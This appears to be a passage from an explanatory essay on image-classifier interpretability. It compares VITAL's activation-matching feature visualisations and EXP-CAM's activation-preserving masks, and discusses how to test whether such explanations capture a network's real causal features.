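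Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, build the comparison with photographs into the search itself. To visualise a class, they take 50 photographs of it and record the activations in several layers. A channel is one feature computed at every position in the image. For each channel, they sort the values from lowest to highest in each photograph and average the sorted lists. The search then changes a noise image until its own sorted lists match. If $a_{(i)}$ is the $i$th smallest of a channel's $n$ values for the image and $\bar a_{(i)}$ is the corresponding average for the photographs, the loss for that channel is

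$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_{(i)}-\bar a_{(i)}\big)^2$$

This discourages repetition, because an image with a dog's head in every corner produces too many high values. But the loss ignores where the values occur, so 0, 0, 1 and 5 match 5, 0, 1 and 0 perfectly.

ResNet-50 gave the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's images and 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which had no part in making the images, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. MACO's results seem to depend heavily on the setting, since six other classifiers had recognised between 82% and 97% of the images that Fel and colleagues made for a different ResNet.

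VITAL's images also had activations typical of their class just before the output. For five dog breeds, the images fell in the middle of the corresponding clusters of photographs. This is expected, because VITAL matches activations shortly before that point. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also matches activation statistics, put its images in the right clusters too, but people would struggle to recognise a dog in them. An image evidently doesn't have to be recognisable to produce natural activations late in the network.

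VITAL has no second model, but the 50 photographs partly act as a prior because they supply the activations that the image has to match, including activations unrelated to the target. Görgün and colleagues noticed this with units inside the network. A unit that responds to an animal's face may be most active in photographs that also contain grass, so matching all the activations adds grass to the picture.

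To address this, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of how much it contributed to the target unit's response. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted image showed mainly the cap and its colour, while the unweighted image also showed the stem. They describe a trade-off between the complete mushroom, which is easier for people to understand, and the cap alone, which is closer to what the network uses. So an image that reproduces the full natural path can show more than the network needs for its decision.

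### When matching activations is the goal

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, go further and train a second model to preserve the activations of one particular photograph. For each photograph $x$, a small autoencoder produces a mask $m$ that keeps some pixels and blacks out the rest, giving $e=m\odot x$. The photograph and the masked version both pass through a frozen ResNet-18. With $\phi_\ell$ for the activations in layer $\ell$, $d$ for a distance and $\alpha_\ell$ for the weight given to each layer, training minimises

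$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}=\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell\,d\big(\phi_\ell(x),\phi_\ell(e)\big)$$

over five layers. Other terms keep the label and the probabilities the same, favour small and compact masks, and require the label to survive when random noise replaces the hidden pixels. Suhail, Anand and Sethi, in *EXP-CAM* (2025), apply the method to more networks and draw diagrams of the most active channels for both the photograph and its masked version.

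For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss breed of dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels, and the network's confidence in its label rose from 0.26 to 0.53. When the researchers used only the losses that match activations and outputs, the mask kept nearly the whole photograph, because a photograph matches itself perfectly. An explanation can therefore get the best possible score on these losses by keeping every pixel, without showing which ones matter to the network.

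A mask that hides 95% of the photograph can't preserve the path completely. Many units in the early layers respond only to a small patch of the image, and they lose all information about that patch if the mask turns it black. The output changes too, as the doubled confidence shows. *EXP-CAM* describes its explanations as "guaranteed to replicate the model's behavior", but training only balances several losses and doesn't guarantee that any of them is small.

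The masks can still suggest useful hypotheses. In one case, ResNet-18 mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paint brush, and the mask kept mainly the decorative print on the seat. Covering the print and running the network again would test whether the print caused the mistake.

Once a method optimises the similarity of activations, a high score mostly confirms that the optimisation worked. A low score still shows that the method failed at its own goal. Better evidence would come from something the method didn't optimise. For VITAL, that could be the positions of the activations, which don't affect its loss. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that their images lose local detail and can have unrealistic structure, so comparing activations position by position might reveal differences that the sorted lists miss. Even this measure would not be entirely independent of the loss, because matching each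 channel's overall level already raises the correlation.

One could also leave some layers out of training and test those, but the choice of layers matters. Each layer's activations determine everything that follows, so if two images match exactly in an early layer, testing later layers would add nothing. Görgün and colleagues found that matching only the first and last blocks of ResNet-50 was enough to produce good pictures. The blocks in between could therefore serve as a test, since matching the sorted lists for the first block still leaves plenty of room for differences afterwards.

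### Similar activations with different causes

A close match in untrained layers would still leave some doubt about whether the same features cause the label. Suppose two images produce the same ranking of activations in a layer with 1,000 units, except that the five most active units for one image are the five least active for the other. The rank correlation is still 0.97. If the score for "lawn mower" depends mostly on those five units, the two images reach their labels for different reasons. Two images can also reach the same label for the same reasons while their activations differ greatly in units that have no effect on it.

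The diagrams in *EXP-CAM* have a related weakness, which is that they ignore whether weights are positive or negative. Suhail and colleagues rate the connection between two channels by multiplying the size of its weights by the activity of the first channel. If one channel adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, the two cancel out, but the diagram shows both as strong connections.

A more direct test is to switch off a unit and measure how the score changes. In the example with four units, switching off the wheel unit lowers the photograph's score from 8 to 5 but leaves the optimised image's score at 9. Switching off the grass unit lowers the photograph's score only to 7 but the optimised image's score to zero. The two high scores therefore have different causes. In a real network, setting a unit to zero may produce a combination of activations that no photograph would, so replacing its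 activation with the value from another photograph would be safer.
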